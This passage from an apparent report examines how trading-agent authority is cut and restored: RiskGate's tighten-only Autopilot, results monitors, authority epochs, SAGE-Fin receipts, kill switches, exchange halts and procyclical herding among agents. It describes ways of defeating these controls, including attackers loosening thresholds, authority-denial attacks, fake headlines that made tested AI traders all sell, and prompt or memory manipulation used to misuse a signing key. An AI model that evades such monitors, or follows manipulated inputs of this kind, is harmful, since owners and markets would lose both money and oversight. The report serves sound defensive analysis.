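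Because the index is an average, it can hide a single serious problem. An agent that trades for one owner has no customer groups to treat unequally, so its fairness distance is always 1. If the threshold learning is also stable, the index is 0.5 when drift reaches its limit and 0, the lowest it can go, when drift is twice the limit. Marín and Chaudhary acknowledge the problem in an example about loan applications. After 300 applications, a straight-line forecast puts the index at zero after another 1,219, but the gap between groups would cross its own limit after only 181 more. RiskGate therefore also classifies the agent by its worst single distance.

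A larger gap for trading is that RiskGate doesn't measure the market. The agent that bought bonds in early 2022 made the same kinds of tool calls as before, so drift in its behaviour would have been low. The current drift measure also ignores transaction amounts, so an agent could multiply its order size without increasing its measured drift.

RiskGate can also block a sensible reaction. Suppose an agent's tool calls are normally 70% price checks, 20% orders and 10% account queries, and in a crash they become 50%, 40% and 10% as the agent sells. The divergence between the two mixes is 0.16 bits, almost twice the limit of 0.085 in Marín and Chaudhary's example, so RiskGate would start blocking actions while the agent was reducing its risk.

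### Automatic changes that only tighten

A component called the Autopilot tightens RiskGate's alarm thresholds if the index falls below 0.3, if the index is forecast to be close to zero, or if any single limit is crossed. If a threshold has reached its tightest setting and the agent is still at the limit, the Autopilot activates a kill switch. The Autopilot is not allowed to loosen thresholds, so only a person can reverse its changes.

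Marín and Chaudhary chose this rule mainly to resist attackers. Suppose measured drift is 0.08 bits against a limit of 0.085, which leaves a margin of only 6% of the limit. If an attacker could get the software to double the limit to 0.17, the margin would become 53% and the agent would look healthy without having changed. They also argue that wrongly blocking an action is less harmful than wrongly allowing one, because a person can later approve an action that RiskGate blocked, whereas money lost to fraud is usually gone.

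That second argument is weaker for trading. Suppose the agent tries to sell 100 shares of ROAR at $50, RiskGate blocks the order, and a person approves it the next morning, when the shares are at $40. The owner has lost $1,000 that the approval can't recover. Blocking a purchase usually means only a missed opportunity, so a tighten-only rule makes more sense for orders that add risk than for orders that reduce it.

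Tightening a limit can also trigger more tightening. Suppose drift is steady at 0.05 bits. With a limit of 0.085, the remaining distance is 41%. If the Autopilot cuts the limit to 0.06, the distance falls to 17%. If it cuts the limit to 0.05, the agent counts as having reached it, which triggers another cut. Marín and Chaudhary note that the Autopilot's own changes make the index look worse, and accept this because the error is on the cautious side. But repeated cuts could shut down an agent whose behaviour never changed.

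The one exception to the rule is a separate learning component, which chooses among seven or eight candidate thresholds for each kind of activity and can relax them over time if the evidence supports that. It receives 1.5 points for blocking an anomaly and loses 1 for missing one. It receives 0.5 for allowing a normal action and loses 2 for blocking one. Marín and Chaudhary describe these rewards as conservative, but in both cases the correct decision scores 2.5 points more than the wrong one. A learner that maximised its score would therefore block an action only if it were more likely than not to be an anomaly, which is a lenient standard for an irreversible transfer.

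RiskGate has no quantitative evaluation. Its examples run the equations on assumed numbers, and Marín and Chaudhary report no detection rates, false-alarm rates or comparisons with simpler controls. They compared the design on paper with eleven published failures of AI agents, and rated its coverage high for two, partial for eight and low for one. They also prove that the Autopilot always has a permitted action available, because it may always stop the agent. The proof doesn't show how often the Autopilot would have to do so.

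### A monitor of results

A third design monitors an agent's results. *Decision Intelligence Runtime* (Huk, 2026) gives the example of an agent that bids for online advertisements and may pay at most $5 per bid. The agent works as designed, but the value of each customer it wins drops to $4, so it can lose up to $1 per bid while staying within its limit. Checking bids one at a time can't catch this, so a separate monitor looks at the results of the last several decisions together.

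If the results cross a threshold, the monitor changes the agent's status. A suspended agent can do nothing, a degraded one loses a particular ability, and an escalation-only one can still make proposals but needs a person to approve each one. Huk includes the milder options because a complete stop can do more damage than the problem it was meant to prevent. For a trading agent in an uncertain market, escalation-only status would still allow sales if someone was there to approve them. Only a person can return the agent to normal, after reviewing what happened.

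Huk also points out that an owner who sets limits from an agent's record has no evidence about actions the current limits block. An agent with a $1,000 order cap, for example, never places a $5,000 order, so its record can't show whether such orders would be safe. Huk suggests giving a second copy of the agent a looser cap and 1% to 5% of the real activity, then logging what it proposes while blocking irreversible effects above the main cap. A person would then have to approve any change to the main agent's limits. For trading, this would produce evidence about the agent's choices but not about how larger orders would affect prices.

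### Who may restore authority

| | ACCA | RiskGate | Decision Intelligence Runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a cut | A condition behind the agent's evidence fails, or a policy rule applies | The agent's behaviour nears or crosses a limit | Recent results cross a threshold |
| Who may restore authority | Software, up to the ceiling, if the evidence applies again and the policy allows it | A person, or slow threshold learning | A person, after a review |
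| After a false alarm | The cut lasts until the monitor corrects itself | The tighter setting usually stays until a person changes it | The restriction stays until the review |
| After a missed change | The agent keeps its old authority | The agent keeps its old authority | The agent keeps its old authority |

All three depend on their monitors in the last case, so an owner still needs a ceiling low enough to keep losses survivable if a monitor fails to raise an alarm. They differ mainly in the consequences of a false alarm.

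Under a tighten-only rule, repeated false alarms keep lowering the limit. Suppose each alarm cuts a $10,000 order cap by 20%, nobody raises it again, and the detector gives a false alarm about every 26 trading days, as in the earlier CUSUM example. After ten false alarms, in roughly a year, the cap would be $1,074. The agent would have lost almost as much of its order size as in S4-U, even though the market had not changed.

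Requiring a person to restore authority prevents this only if the person has time to judge each case. At one false alarm per 1,000 one-minute returns, the owner of a single agent would face about 98 unnecessary reviews a year. Many retail customers would probably start restoring authority without checking, and the reviews would then add delay but little protection.

Automatic restoration avoids that burden but relies more on the monitor. A faulty data feed that makes a volatile market look calm could return an agent to live trading while the market is still volatile. An attacker could try to cause the same error on purpose. In S4-U, such an error would allow live orders of up to $10,000, and the $30,000 ceiling would still hold even if the policy were also wrong. Attackers can also set off alarms that repeatedly remove an agent's authority, which Shajari calls an authority-denial attack.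 Under a tighten-only rule, one successful attack keeps the agent restricted until someone intervenes.

Shajari suggests that authority may need to fall faster than it rises, with a waiting period before it returns so that it doesn't keep switching back and forth. An owner could also choose who restores authority based on why it was cut. If an agent lost live trading because volatility left the tested range, the reason for the cut disappears once volatility returns to that range, and software could restore authority after the waiting period. If the agent lost it because it behaved strangely, a calmer market doesn't explain that behaviour, so a person should find out what happened before restoring authority.

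## How does a cut in authority reach live orders and open positions?

When software or a person cuts a trading agent's authority, the new limits apply to the agent's next request. By then the agent may already have orders waiting in a queue or at an exchange, and it may hold positions that keep losing money until someone trades.

### An approval that outlives its conditions

Suppose an agent with a $10,000 order cap asks to buy $8,000 of ROAR, and the software approves the order and queues it. Twenty seconds later, volatility crosses a threshold and the cap drops to $1,000. Ten seconds after that, the program that sends orders to the broker reaches the purchase. If it checks only whether the order was approved, it sends an order for eight times the current cap.

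ACCA, the design that ties permissions to evidence, prevents this by giving each version of the agent's authority a number, which Shajari calls an authority epoch. The number goes up by one whenever the agent's authority changes, and every approval carries the number that was current when the software issued it. Before an order leaves, a gateway compares the approval's number with the current one and rejects the order if they differ. The agent can then ask for approval again, but the $8,000 purchase would fail under the new cap.

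The version number shows that an agent's authority has changed, but not whether it grew or shrank. In S4-U, the agent regained its old limits under version 3, so an order left over from version 1 would still fail the comparison. Rejecting that order is sensible because its price would also be out of date. But the prototype keeps a single number for all of an agent's permissions, so a cut in the largest permitted purchase also cancels the approval of a queued sale. The sale then has to wait for new approval while the price may be falling.

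Test S10 checks the version comparison. The software approves an order under version 1. A change then makes the supporting evidence inapplicable, and the agent's authority shrinks under version 2. The gateway rejects the order, and the simulated broker receives nothing. In a control run, the change is irrelevant, so the version stays the same and the order goes through. The test presents the old approval directly to the gateway after the change, so it doesn't cover a real queue or a change that arrives during the check.

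Some conditions concern only one order. In another of Shajari's examples, someone withdraws the compliance clearance for an $8,000 order while the agent keeps its $10,000 cap. The agent's general authority hasn't changed, so the version number stays the same. Detecting the withdrawal would require a second version number for the conditions behind individual approvals, and the prototype doesn't have one.

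*Vibe-Trading* (2026) reports more extensive tests of the same kind. Of its 250 test cases, 74 concern trading authority. The tests pair a valid action that must go through with an altered one that the software must block, and count how many orders reach a test broker. All 250 passed, with network connections switched off. Like S10, these tests show that the code follows its rules in prepared situations.

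### Rechecking the facts

A version number changes only after software has detected a change and recalculated the agent's authority. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Is Not Authority*, propose rechecking the facts behind an approval when it is used. In one of their examples, an agent recommends buying a share, then repeats the recommendation in the same words after news has come out, without checking whether the reasons still hold.

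Their design, SAGE-Fin, issues a receipt for each approved message, order or risk policy. The receipt records the exact content, the account concerned, an expiry time and the conditions that must still hold, such as a recent price or a maximum probability that the market is in a stressed regime. When the agent uses the receipt, the software uses current information to work out again what evidence the action needs. If a condition has failed, the software rejects the action. The agent then has to request a new receipt, because attaching new evidence to the old one doesn't make it valid again.

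Each receipt also serves only one purpose. For example, a receipt that reserves margin for an order can't authorise sending the order, because reserving margin doesn't include checking the live price.

Tang and colleagues tested the rules on 616 prepared cases. Eight began with a valid approval followed by a change for the worse, and the software rejected all eight at the point of use. A simpler version that checked conditions only when issuing a receipt let 90 cases through, 61 of which the full version rejected. A working prototype made the same decision as the reference rules in all 616 cases. But the same team wrote the rules, the cases and the expected answers, so the paper treats the results as a test of conformance to the rules, not of safety.

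The evidence from real use is limited to customer messages. Tang and colleagues describe three failures that an earlier system at a digital-asset platform made and did not catch. In one, the agent quoted a customer's fee from a general schedule, although the fee depended on an account tier for which it had no current record. SAGE-Fin later checked real messages at the platform and received favourable reviews, but the paper gives no error rates. The part of SAGE-Fin that governs orders has run only in tests. The prototype doesn't keep a list of used receipts, so an agent could send the same order twice on one receipt.

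### The gap before acceptance

Checking an order just before submission leaves much less time for conditions to change before the exchange accepts the order. Suppose software cuts an agent's authority at one random moment in a 390-minute trading day. If an order waits four minutes between its last check and the exchange's acceptance, the chance that the cut falls in that gap is about 1%. With a 50-millisecond gap, the chance is about one in 470,000. The real chance is higher, because large price moves tend to trigger both orders and cuts.

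When one system checks an order and another accepts it, authority can be cut between the two steps. Shajari points out that once an outside provider has irrevocably accepted an order, a later version change can't stop it. The exchange could close this gap only by comparing the version numbers and accepting the order in one indivisible step. S10 didn't test this because its simulated broker didn't use version numbers.

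The check on an order can also allow for later changes. *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) describes software that tests blockchain trades against a band of possible prices and approves a trade only if its cost would stay within the owner's limit at the worst price in the band. With a limit of 3%, the software rejected three legitimate trades of about $100,000 to $117,000. They would have cost 2.2% to 2.6%, but their worst-case cost was above 3%. With a narrower band, the software would have approved them but given less protection against a price change.

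A trading venue can close the gap by running the owner's check itself, as Bhati proposes for crypto exchanges in *Bounded Authority*. Owners now usually give the agent a key that signs transactions, so anyone who manipulates the agent's prompt or memory can also misuse the key. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026), a review of such systems, advises that an agent never hold a long-lived key directly.

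In Bhati's design, the owner registers a risk policy on a blockchain and authorises a short-lived key. The venue's sequencer, the program that puts incoming orders in sequence, verifies the key and applies the policy before an order takes effect. It also signs a record of every accepted order. If the venue accepts an order that breaks the policy, outsiders can use the record to prove it, and the venue faces a financial penalty.

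On two rented servers, the venue typically returned a signed acceptance of an order in 124 microseconds, and 99% of the time within 128. These figures don't cover cuts in authority. A new policy would presumably have to wait for the blockchain to record it, which usually takes far longer. The short-lived key limits this delay. If each key lasts ten minutes, an owner can shut the agent out within ten minutes by refusing to renew the key. Like any exchange, the venue can't enforce a limit that covers what the owner holds elsewhere.

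### Resting orders and kill functions

A resting order is one that an exchange has accepted and holds until the market reaches its price. Suppose ROAR trades at $50, and the agent places an order to buy 100 shares if the price falls to $45. Two hours later, software cuts the agent's authority because the market has become volatile. The order passed every check when the agent sent it, and it is still at the exchange. It will fill only if ROAR drops 10%, which is when the owner would least want to buy.

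The owner can ask the exchange to cancel the order, but a seller may trade against it first. The exchange processes messages in sequence, so the owner doesn't know whether the cancellation worked until the reply arrives. The order may also have been partly filled.

RTS 6, the European technical standards described earlier, requires firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders at every venue they are connected to. A firm must also know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order. Compliance staff must have access to the kill function or be in direct contact with someone who does. A separate standard requires trading venues to have their own kill function, partly for members who can't cancel their own orders.

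The US market access rule doesn't specifically require a kill switch, although many exchanges offer one. Both sets of rules apply to firms. If a retail customer disconnects an agent, the agent's resting orders may remain until the customer or the broker cancels them.

A useful kill switch has to block new orders as well as cancel existing ones, because faulty software can keep sending more, as Knight Capital's server did in 2012. Even then, the switch would have left Knight with the long and short positions it had already built up.

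### Exchange pauses

Exchanges can stop all traders at once. After the 2010 flash crash, US exchanges introduced Limit Up-Limit Down, which keeps each share's trades within a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. For shares above $3, the band is normally 5% either side for large companies and 10% for most others. The band is wider for cheaper shares and doubles for large companies near the close.

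If ROAR, a small company, has averaged $50, it can't trade below $45. When the lowest offer to sell falls to $45, the share enters a limit state. If traders don't clear those offers within 15 seconds, the listing exchange pauses trading for five minutes and reopens it with an auction. A separate rule halts the whole market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. The 7% and 13% halts don't apply in the last 35 minutes of the day. A 20% fall ends trading for the day.

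Because the band moves with recent prices, a steady decline may never cause a pause. If ROAR falls 1% a minute, its price stays only about 2.5% below the five-minute average, well inside the band, yet after half an hour it has lost 26%. A pause also doesn't depend on any one agent's authority, which is partly why owners still need their own controls, as the simulation with 400 agents suggested.

### Choices for an open position

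An owner can respond to a cut in authority in several ways, and can combine some of them.

| Response | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze new orders | New trades by the agent | Positions can lose money, and resting orders can fill |
| Cancel resting orders | Fills at prices chosen under old conditions | Positions may lose their stop-losses |
| Reduce-only mode | Larger positions | The agent may sell too fast or at a bad time |
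| Hand over to a person | Further decisions by the agent | Nothing happens until the person acts |
| Forced liquidation | Further losses once the positions are closed | The sale may get a poor price or follow a false alarm |

Freezing is the simplest option, and it works best for shares bought without borrowing. If the agent used borrowed money, the broker or exchange can still close a frozen position. For example, say the agent bought $10,000 of ROAR and borrowed half the money. US rules require the owner's stake to stay at or above 25% of the shares' value, and it falls below that if the price drops by more than a third. The broker can then usually sell the shares without asking. In crypto futures with leverage of five, a fall of less than 20% is enough for the exchange to close the position.

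Reduce-only mode lets the owner close positions, but it also has a timing problem. Suppose the agent holds 100 shares, with a stop-loss order to sell them at $45, and it now sends an order to sell 100 at the current price. Each order alone would reduce the position, but if both fill, the agent has sold 200 shares and is short 100. The check therefore has to count resting orders, or the exchange has to recheck the position at each fill.

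Forced liquidation is the only response that removes the position without further decisions by the agent or the owner. It is also the most expensive response to a false alarm, because a large sale lowers the price the owner receives.

*Axient* (2026), a design for borrowing in prediction markets, restricts trading in stages. After a set time, it bars orders that increase risk. Later, but before the market's scheduled close, it automatically sells enough to repay the loan, and the owner keeps the rest of the holding unless they chose to close it completely. This works because the closing time is known in advance, which is rarely true of a market crash. According to the paper, automatic sales may be impossible if the owner alone controls the account's keys and can refuse to sign.

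### When a halt raises the risk

Stopping an agent can make its owner's position riskier even if the agent borrowed nothing. Suppose an agent has sold put options on 10,000 ROAR shares at a strike price of $50, with 21 trading days left. It loses money if ROAR falls, so it hedges by selling ROAR shares short. The number of shares depends on the option's delta, which is the change in its value for a $1 rise in the share price. In the standard Black–Scholes model, ignoring interest and dividends, the delta of a put is

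$$\delta = N(d) - 1, \qquad d = \frac{\ln(S/K)}{\sigma\sqrt{T}} + \frac{\sigma\sqrt{T}}{2}$$

where $S$ is the share price, $K$ the strike price, $\sigma$ the daily volatility and $T$ the number of trading days left. $N(d)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $d$.

With ROAR at $50 and daily volatility of 2%, the puts' delta is −0.482. For small price moves, selling the puts therefore gives the agent the same exposure as owning 4,820 shares, which it can offset by shorting 4,820 shares. As the price falls, the puts become more sensitive to price moves, so the agent has to short more shares to stay hedged.

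| ROAR's price | Short position needed | Unhedged exposure if the agent stays at 4,820 |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 4,820 shares | None |
| $45 | 8,650 shares | 3,830 shares |
| $40 | 9,920 shares | 5,100 shares |

Suppose ROAR drops quickly to $45, and a volatility alarm stops the agent from trading before it can adjust. The owner's exposure rises from zero to the equivalent of 3,830 shares, although the agent hasn't placed an order. If the price continues to $40, the total loss is about $33,600. A single adjustment at $45 would have limited the loss to about $14,500. These figures assume the option's volatility stays at 2% and almost no time passes. In a real fall, volatility would probably rise, which would make the puts more expensive and increase both losses.

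The agent needs to sell another 3,830 shares of ROAR, but a simple reduce-only mode that checks each asset separately would block the order because it enlarges the agent's short position. A smaller order cap could also block the sale, which is worth about $172,000. The agent could still buy back the puts, but with ROAR at $45 they would cost about $52,700, compared with the $18,300 it received for them.

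Forced liquidation can also go wrong if it closes the positions in the wrong order. Shares are usually easier to trade than options, so a liquidation program might start by buying back the 4,820 shares. Until it had also closed the puts, the owner's exposure would be 8,650 shares, more than twice what it was before the liquidation.

A better rule for this agent would allow any trade that reduces the combined exposure of its shares and options. Software outside the agent would have to calculate that exposure, because an agent with a faulty estimate of delta could otherwise take on more risk under this rule.

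### Waiting for a person

People are slow compared with markets, so handing the decision to a person may not be safer than using one of these rules. In the flash crash, Accenture's shares lost almost all their value in three minutes. The five-second pause in E-mini futures gave trading programs time to respond, but hardly anyone could have read and judged an approval request in that time.

RTS 6 requires firms to monitor their algorithms in real time, with alerts no more than five seconds after the event. In five seconds, a venue as fast as Bhati's could accept about 40,000 orders one after another. The person who receives the alert still has to find out what the agent holds, which orders are resting and which positions hedge each other.

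Approving every order is hard for an owner to sustain even on a calm day. An agent that proposes one trade a minute makes 390 requests a day, and reviewing each for 30 seconds would take more than three hours. The owner also approves each order using information from before the wait, so software has to recheck the order after approval, as SAGE-Fin does.

People judge better before the market moves, so the owner of the hedging agent could decide in advance which trades it may still make after a cut in authority. A hedge for puts on 10,000 shares never needs a short position of more than 10,000 shares. The owner could therefore approve hedging sales until the short position reaches that size, and block any other trade that adds risk.

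## Can adaptive limits make a crisis worse?

A cap that shrinks as volatility rises can protect one owner, because one agent's sales barely move the price. If hundreds of agents use the same cap, they all sell at once when volatility rises. Their sales lower the price and raise volatility further, so their caps shrink again. Economists call such a rule procyclical, meaning it strengthens a market move already under way.

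### How a 3% fall becomes 14%

Suppose 300 agents each hold $10 million of one company's shares under the risk-budget cap described earlier. The cap allows $10 million at a daily volatility of 1%, and half as much if volatility doubles. Each evening the agents update their volatility estimate, giving the latest return a weight of 6%, and the next day they sell whatever exceeds the new cap. Every $100 million of sales lowers the price by 1%. Bad news lowers the price by 3% on the first day, and after that only the agents' sales move it.

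| Day | Price change | Volatility estimate | Cap per agent | Total sales the next day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.0% (news) | 1.22% | $8.2 million | $444 million |
| 2 | −4.4% | 1.60% | $6.2 million | $487 million |
| 3 | −4.9% | 1.96% | $5.1 million | $248 million |
| 4 | −2.5% | 1.99% | $5.0 million | None |

The price ends 14% down. The loop stops because the agents have less to sell after each round. With 100 agents instead of 300, it stops after one round, and the price falls 4.4%. The danger therefore depends on how much of the market follows the rule, which a single owner can't observe.

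Each owner would lose $300,000 if nobody sold and about $1.2 million if everyone sold. But an owner whose agent held on while the others sold would lose $1.4 million, so selling is the better choice for each owner acting alone.

### Endogenous risk

Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2010), in *Endogenous and Systemic Risk*, call the volatility that traders create by reacting to perceived risk "endogenous risk". They describe the market's equilibrium as a fixed point:

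$$\sigma^* = F(\sigma^*)$$

The function $F$ turns the volatility that traders expect into the volatility that results once they have acted on it. As a simple illustration, let $F(\sigma) = \sigma_0 + b\sigma$, where $\sigma_0$ is the volatility from news alone and $b$ is the strength of the traders' reaction. The fixed point is then

$$\sigma^* = \frac{\sigma_0}{1-b}$$

With $\sigma_0$ at 0.8%, volatility settles at 1% if $b$ is 0.2, 2% if $b$ is 0.6, and 4% if $b$ is 0.8, even though the news is equally volatile in all three cases.

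*Procyclical Leverage and Endogenous Risk* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2012) assumes that financial institutions are risk neutral, meaning they care only about expected profit, and derives exact formulas for leverage and volatility in a market with such institutions. Because the institutions do not fear losses, any feedback must come from the system itself.

Data on real institutions fit part of this theory. In *Procyclical Leverage and Value-at-Risk*, Adrian and Shin (2014) found that banks and similar firms have lower leverage when their value at risk is higher. In their model, firms keep their chance of default constant, which forces them to cut borrowing substantially in a downturn.

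Risk-based limits can still be worth having. *Intermediary Leverage Cycles and Financial Stability* (Adrian and Boyarchenko, 2014) compares a model economy that has them with one in which leverage stays constant. The economy with risk-based limits grew faster and fluctuated less in normal times, but it was exposed to systemic crises that arose within it. The owner of a trading agent faces a similar trade-off on a smaller scale, because an adaptive cap keeps risk steadier on most days but may contribute to a rare, much larger fall.

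### August 2007

In the week of 6 August 2007, a group of quantitative hedge funds suffered unprecedented losses. These funds bought shares that a model ranked highly and sold short the ones it ranked poorly, so that their gains and losses from a general rise or fall in the market would roughly cancel out.

Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, propose that one or more large portfolios of this kind were closed rapidly. Closing one meant selling the shares it held and buying back the ones it had shorted, which moved prices against every fund with similar positions. Borrowing magnified the losses. Suppose a fund has $100 million of capital, $400 million of shares and $400 million of short positions. If its shares fall 2% and the shorted ones rise 2%, it loses $16 million, or 16% of its capital.

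Khandani and Lo inferred the sale from hedge-fund returns and a simulated strategy, not from the seller's records. They think the sale was probably forced, "possibly due to a margin call or a risk reduction". They also suggest the first losses set off stop-loss and deleveraging rules at other funds later in the week.

Khandani and Lo (2011) followed up with transaction data in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* Their simulations point to a brief unwind on 1 August, from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m., and a longer one on 6 August, from the opening until 1 p.m. From 8 August, some market makers (firms that stand ready to buy and sell) also temporarily withdrew capital, leaving less money to absorb the sales.

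The evidence for crowding is good, because funds with similar strategies lost money together. The evidence for a link to risk limits is weaker, because nobody has shown why the first seller sold. A fixed limit could also have caused later sales. If the fund in the example had to keep its total positions to no more than eight times its capital, the $16 million loss would force it to close $128 million of positions, even if its volatility estimate hadn't changed.

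### August 2024

On 5 August 2024, the TOPIX index of Japanese shares fell 12% in a day. Aquilina, Lombardi and colleagues (2024) studied the episode for the Bank for International Settlements in *The market turbulence and carry trade unwind of August 2024*. It began with disappointing economic news from the United States, and then investors started closing leveraged positions in shares and currencies.

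Many of the currency positions were carry trades, in which an investor borrows in a currency with low interest rates, such as the yen, and invests in one with higher rates. The trade loses money if the yen rises, and closing it means buying yen, which pushes the yen up further. The BIS roughly estimates that these trades totaled $250 billion and says gaps in the data probably make that figure too low.

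This episode is more closely linked to adaptive limits than the 2007 one. Lenders and exchanges require traders to post margin, a deposit against losses, and typically demand more when volatility rises. A trader who can't pay has to cut the position, much as an agent does when its cap shrinks. The BIS calls the episode another example of volatility made worse by procyclical deleveraging and margin increases.

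But it doesn't distinguish between sales caused by margin and sales by investors who wanted to stop losing money. BIS's *Hedge fund exposure to the carry trade* (2024) found that hedge funds had become more exposed to the markets at the centre of the turbulence. Its data stop before early August, so it supports crowding as a weakness but doesn't show which funds sold or why. Markets also stabilised quickly, so the loop didn't continue for long.

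The same pattern appeared on a smaller scale in 2026. After war broke out in the Middle East, hedge funds cut their net borrowing against UK government bonds by £19 billion, or 21%, according to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*. Their sales amplified the rise in bond yields, but the market kept working. In July, deleveraging also deepened a fall in AI companies' shares without spreading to core markets, according to The Straits Times' *AI valuations could see ‘sharper correction’, Bank of England warns*. Forced selling can make a fall worse, but it doesn't usually lead to a collapse.

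### Shared models and shared formulas

None of these episodes depended on AI agents, which could add new reasons for traders to act alike. Developers build many agents on the same few language models and connect them to the same news. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* reviews early measurements of the effect. In one study of a prediction market, ten AI forecasters were worth only about 1.4 independent ones. If every pair of forecasters has the same correlation $\rho$ between their errors, the equivalent number of independent forecasters is

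$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

If ten forecasters are worth only 1.4 independent ones, the correlation between them is about 0.68. At that correlation, even a million forecasters would be worth fewer than 1.5. Another study found that AI traders that read the same misleading commentary mispriced assets together, and that more capable models acted more alike.

Even agents running the same model can trade differently, as the earlier tests showed. Random differences mostly cancel out in a large group, but a shared reaction to news does not. The three models in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* responded very differently to price changes alone, yet all three sold their whole position after one fake headline. In the simulated market with 400 agents, that headline caused a crash in every run.

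The safety rule itself may be the most reliable source of similar behaviour. Two language models may interpret the same news story differently, but programs that apply the same volatility formula to the same prices will always calculate the same cap.

### What authorities said in 2026

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee watches for threats to the whole UK financial system. At its March meeting, it found little evidence that firms had adopted advanced AI in a way that posed a systemic risk. Firms were hardly using it for core trading, partly because they found it too hard to interpret and predict. But the committee expected the risk to increase, "potentially rapidly". It also warned that a firm's incentives might not reflect the harm its agents could do to the market, as with the 300 owners above.

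Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden told Parliament in an April letter that the Bank would test for herding by AI agents that could amplify a sell-off (reported in Reuters, *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*, 2026). In a June speech, *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) called on central banks to adapt fast. She also said, in remarks carried by Euronext, that existing rules weren't written for autonomous agents and that people couldn't realistically approve every action. The Bank is considering circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across the market if AI models malfunctioned.

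The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) says that trading firms mostly use more autonomous forms of AI for research, coding and surveillance. The Bank and the BIS are running Project Logos, which places language-model portfolio managers in a simulated market to study how they behave together.

An October survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, another UK regulator, found wider use of agents but little full autonomy. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that, among firms that answered the full survey, 46% had agents that could act within defined restrictions and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports 105 full responses and notes that they describe the participating firms, not the whole sector. In November the committee still considered agents' role in systemically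 important functions limited. The November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) says that recent incidents showed how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them.

In June, Democrats on the US House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC chair 13 questions about herding and correlated decisions by AI trading agents.

These judgements rest mostly on evidence from regulated firms. CNA's *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That’s terrifying*, a commentary by a hydrologist with no trading experience, argues that regulators are overlooking agents that individuals build at home, often on the same few models. This gap in monitoring is real, but the known sums are still small. The $250 million in Robinhood's agent accounts is about a sixteenth of the sale at the centre of the 2010 flash crash. That amount could disrupt one thinly traded share but probably not a major market.

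### Testing the remedies

Designers can weaken the loop in several ways. The table applies four of them to the 300 agents above, for the original 3% shock and an 8% shock, and gives the total fall, including the shock itself.

| Rule | After a 3% shock | After an 8% shock |
|---|---|---|
| Sell all of the excess the next day | 14.0% | 24.2% |
| Block purchases but force no sales | 3.0% | 8.0% |
| Sell a quarter of the excess each day | 5.2% | 17.3% |
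| Never assume volatility below 2% when setting the cap | 3.0% | 8.1% |
| 200 of the 300 agents wait until estimated volatility reaches 2% | 4.4% | 24.2% |

Blocking new risk removes the forced sales, but each agent keeps its old position. After the 8% shock, an agent holds $9.2 million at an estimated volatility of 2.2%, so its 99% loss is about $469,000, twice the permitted amount. The rule can also block agents that would have bought after the fall, which reduces demand just when the market needs more. An owner's rule also cannot stop a lender from closing a leveraged position.

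Gradual cuts work well for a small shock. Smaller daily sales cause smaller daily price moves, and the volatility estimate rises much less because it squares each move. Gradual cuts help less after a large shock because the agents still have a lot to sell. Three days after the 8% fall, each agent holds $6.0 million, well above its $4.4 million cap. Each owner also has a reason to sell faster than the others to get a better price, so a voluntary agreement to sell slowly might not last.

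A limit based on stressed volatility reduces positions before a crisis begins. With an assumed minimum of 2%, no agent ever holds more than $5 million, and it would take a one-day move of more than 7% to raise the volatility estimate from its usual 1% to above that minimum. Agents therefore hold smaller positions in calm markets, and a good strategy earns about half as much. This limit also fails if the next crisis is much worse than the one the owner assumed.

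The UK bond market offers some evidence that preparing in advance helps. In autumn 2022, funds that used borrowed money to manage pension schemes' risks had to sell government bonds as prices fell, which pushed prices down further. Regulators then made these funds hold enough cash and other liquid assets to withstand very severe stresses. In March 2026, ten-year UK yields rose by 0.74 percentage points after the war began, and the Financial Policy Committee judged that the funds had remained resilient, partly because of those rules. The two shocks were different, though, so the comparison isn't a clean test of the rules.

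Different triggers prevent most of the damage from a small shock, because the 200 slower agents never reach theirs. But the 8% shock pushes the estimate above 2% on the first day, and all 300 agents sell together. Spreading the triggers over a wide range might avoid this, but each group's sales could then set off the next group. Owners don't know one another's settings, and many may copy the same default. A regulator could collect the settings from firms, but not easily from people running agents at home.

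A market-wide halt of the kind Breeden described would stop the sales while it lasted and give people time to find a fault. But it wouldn't change the caps in this example, so the agents would still have the same excess to sell when trading resumed, unless their owners had used the pause to loosen the rule.

The most promising combination may be to start from a cap that already allows for stress, block purchases at once, and sell gradually, and only if volatility stays high. These calculations are better for comparing rules than for predicting a crash because they leave out other investors, who might buy at lower prices or join the selling.

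### Costs to a single owner

An adaptive limit can cost its owner money even if no other agent uses one. Suppose a false alarm makes an agent sell half of a $10 million position and buy it back soon afterwards, at a cost of 0.1% each way, or $10,000 in total. With one false alarm every 26 trading days, as in the earlier detector example, the owner pays almost $100,000 a year, not counting any gains missed while the position was halved.

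Those missed gains can be much larger. The TOPIX rose 9.3% the day after its 12% fall in August 2024. Suppose an agent had held $10 million of the index with an estimated volatility of 1%. After the fall, its cap would have shrunk to $3.2 million. If it had sold the excess before the rebound, it would have lost about $900,000 over the two days, compared with $380,000 for an owner who held on. The rebound would then have lowered the cap again, to about $2.7 million, because a large rise increases estimated volatility just as a large fall does. The sale would have helped if the index had kept falling, and nobody could be sure that evening whether it would.

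Waiting for calm before restoring authority doesn't remove the problem. In August 2007, two full trading days separated the brief unwind from the much longer one. An agent that waited two days would have regained its authority just before the larger losses. Waiting several weeks would have avoided those losses, but in 2024 the same wait would have kept the agent out of the recovery.

An owner who runs every agent from one detector also depends on that detector's data. In the earlier example of a $49 price recorded as $4.90, the volatility estimate would jump from 1% to 22%, and a $10 million cap would drop to about $450,000. The agents would then try to sell more than 95% of their holdings. If a supplier provided the same feed to many owners, the error could start the loop even though nothing had happened in the market.

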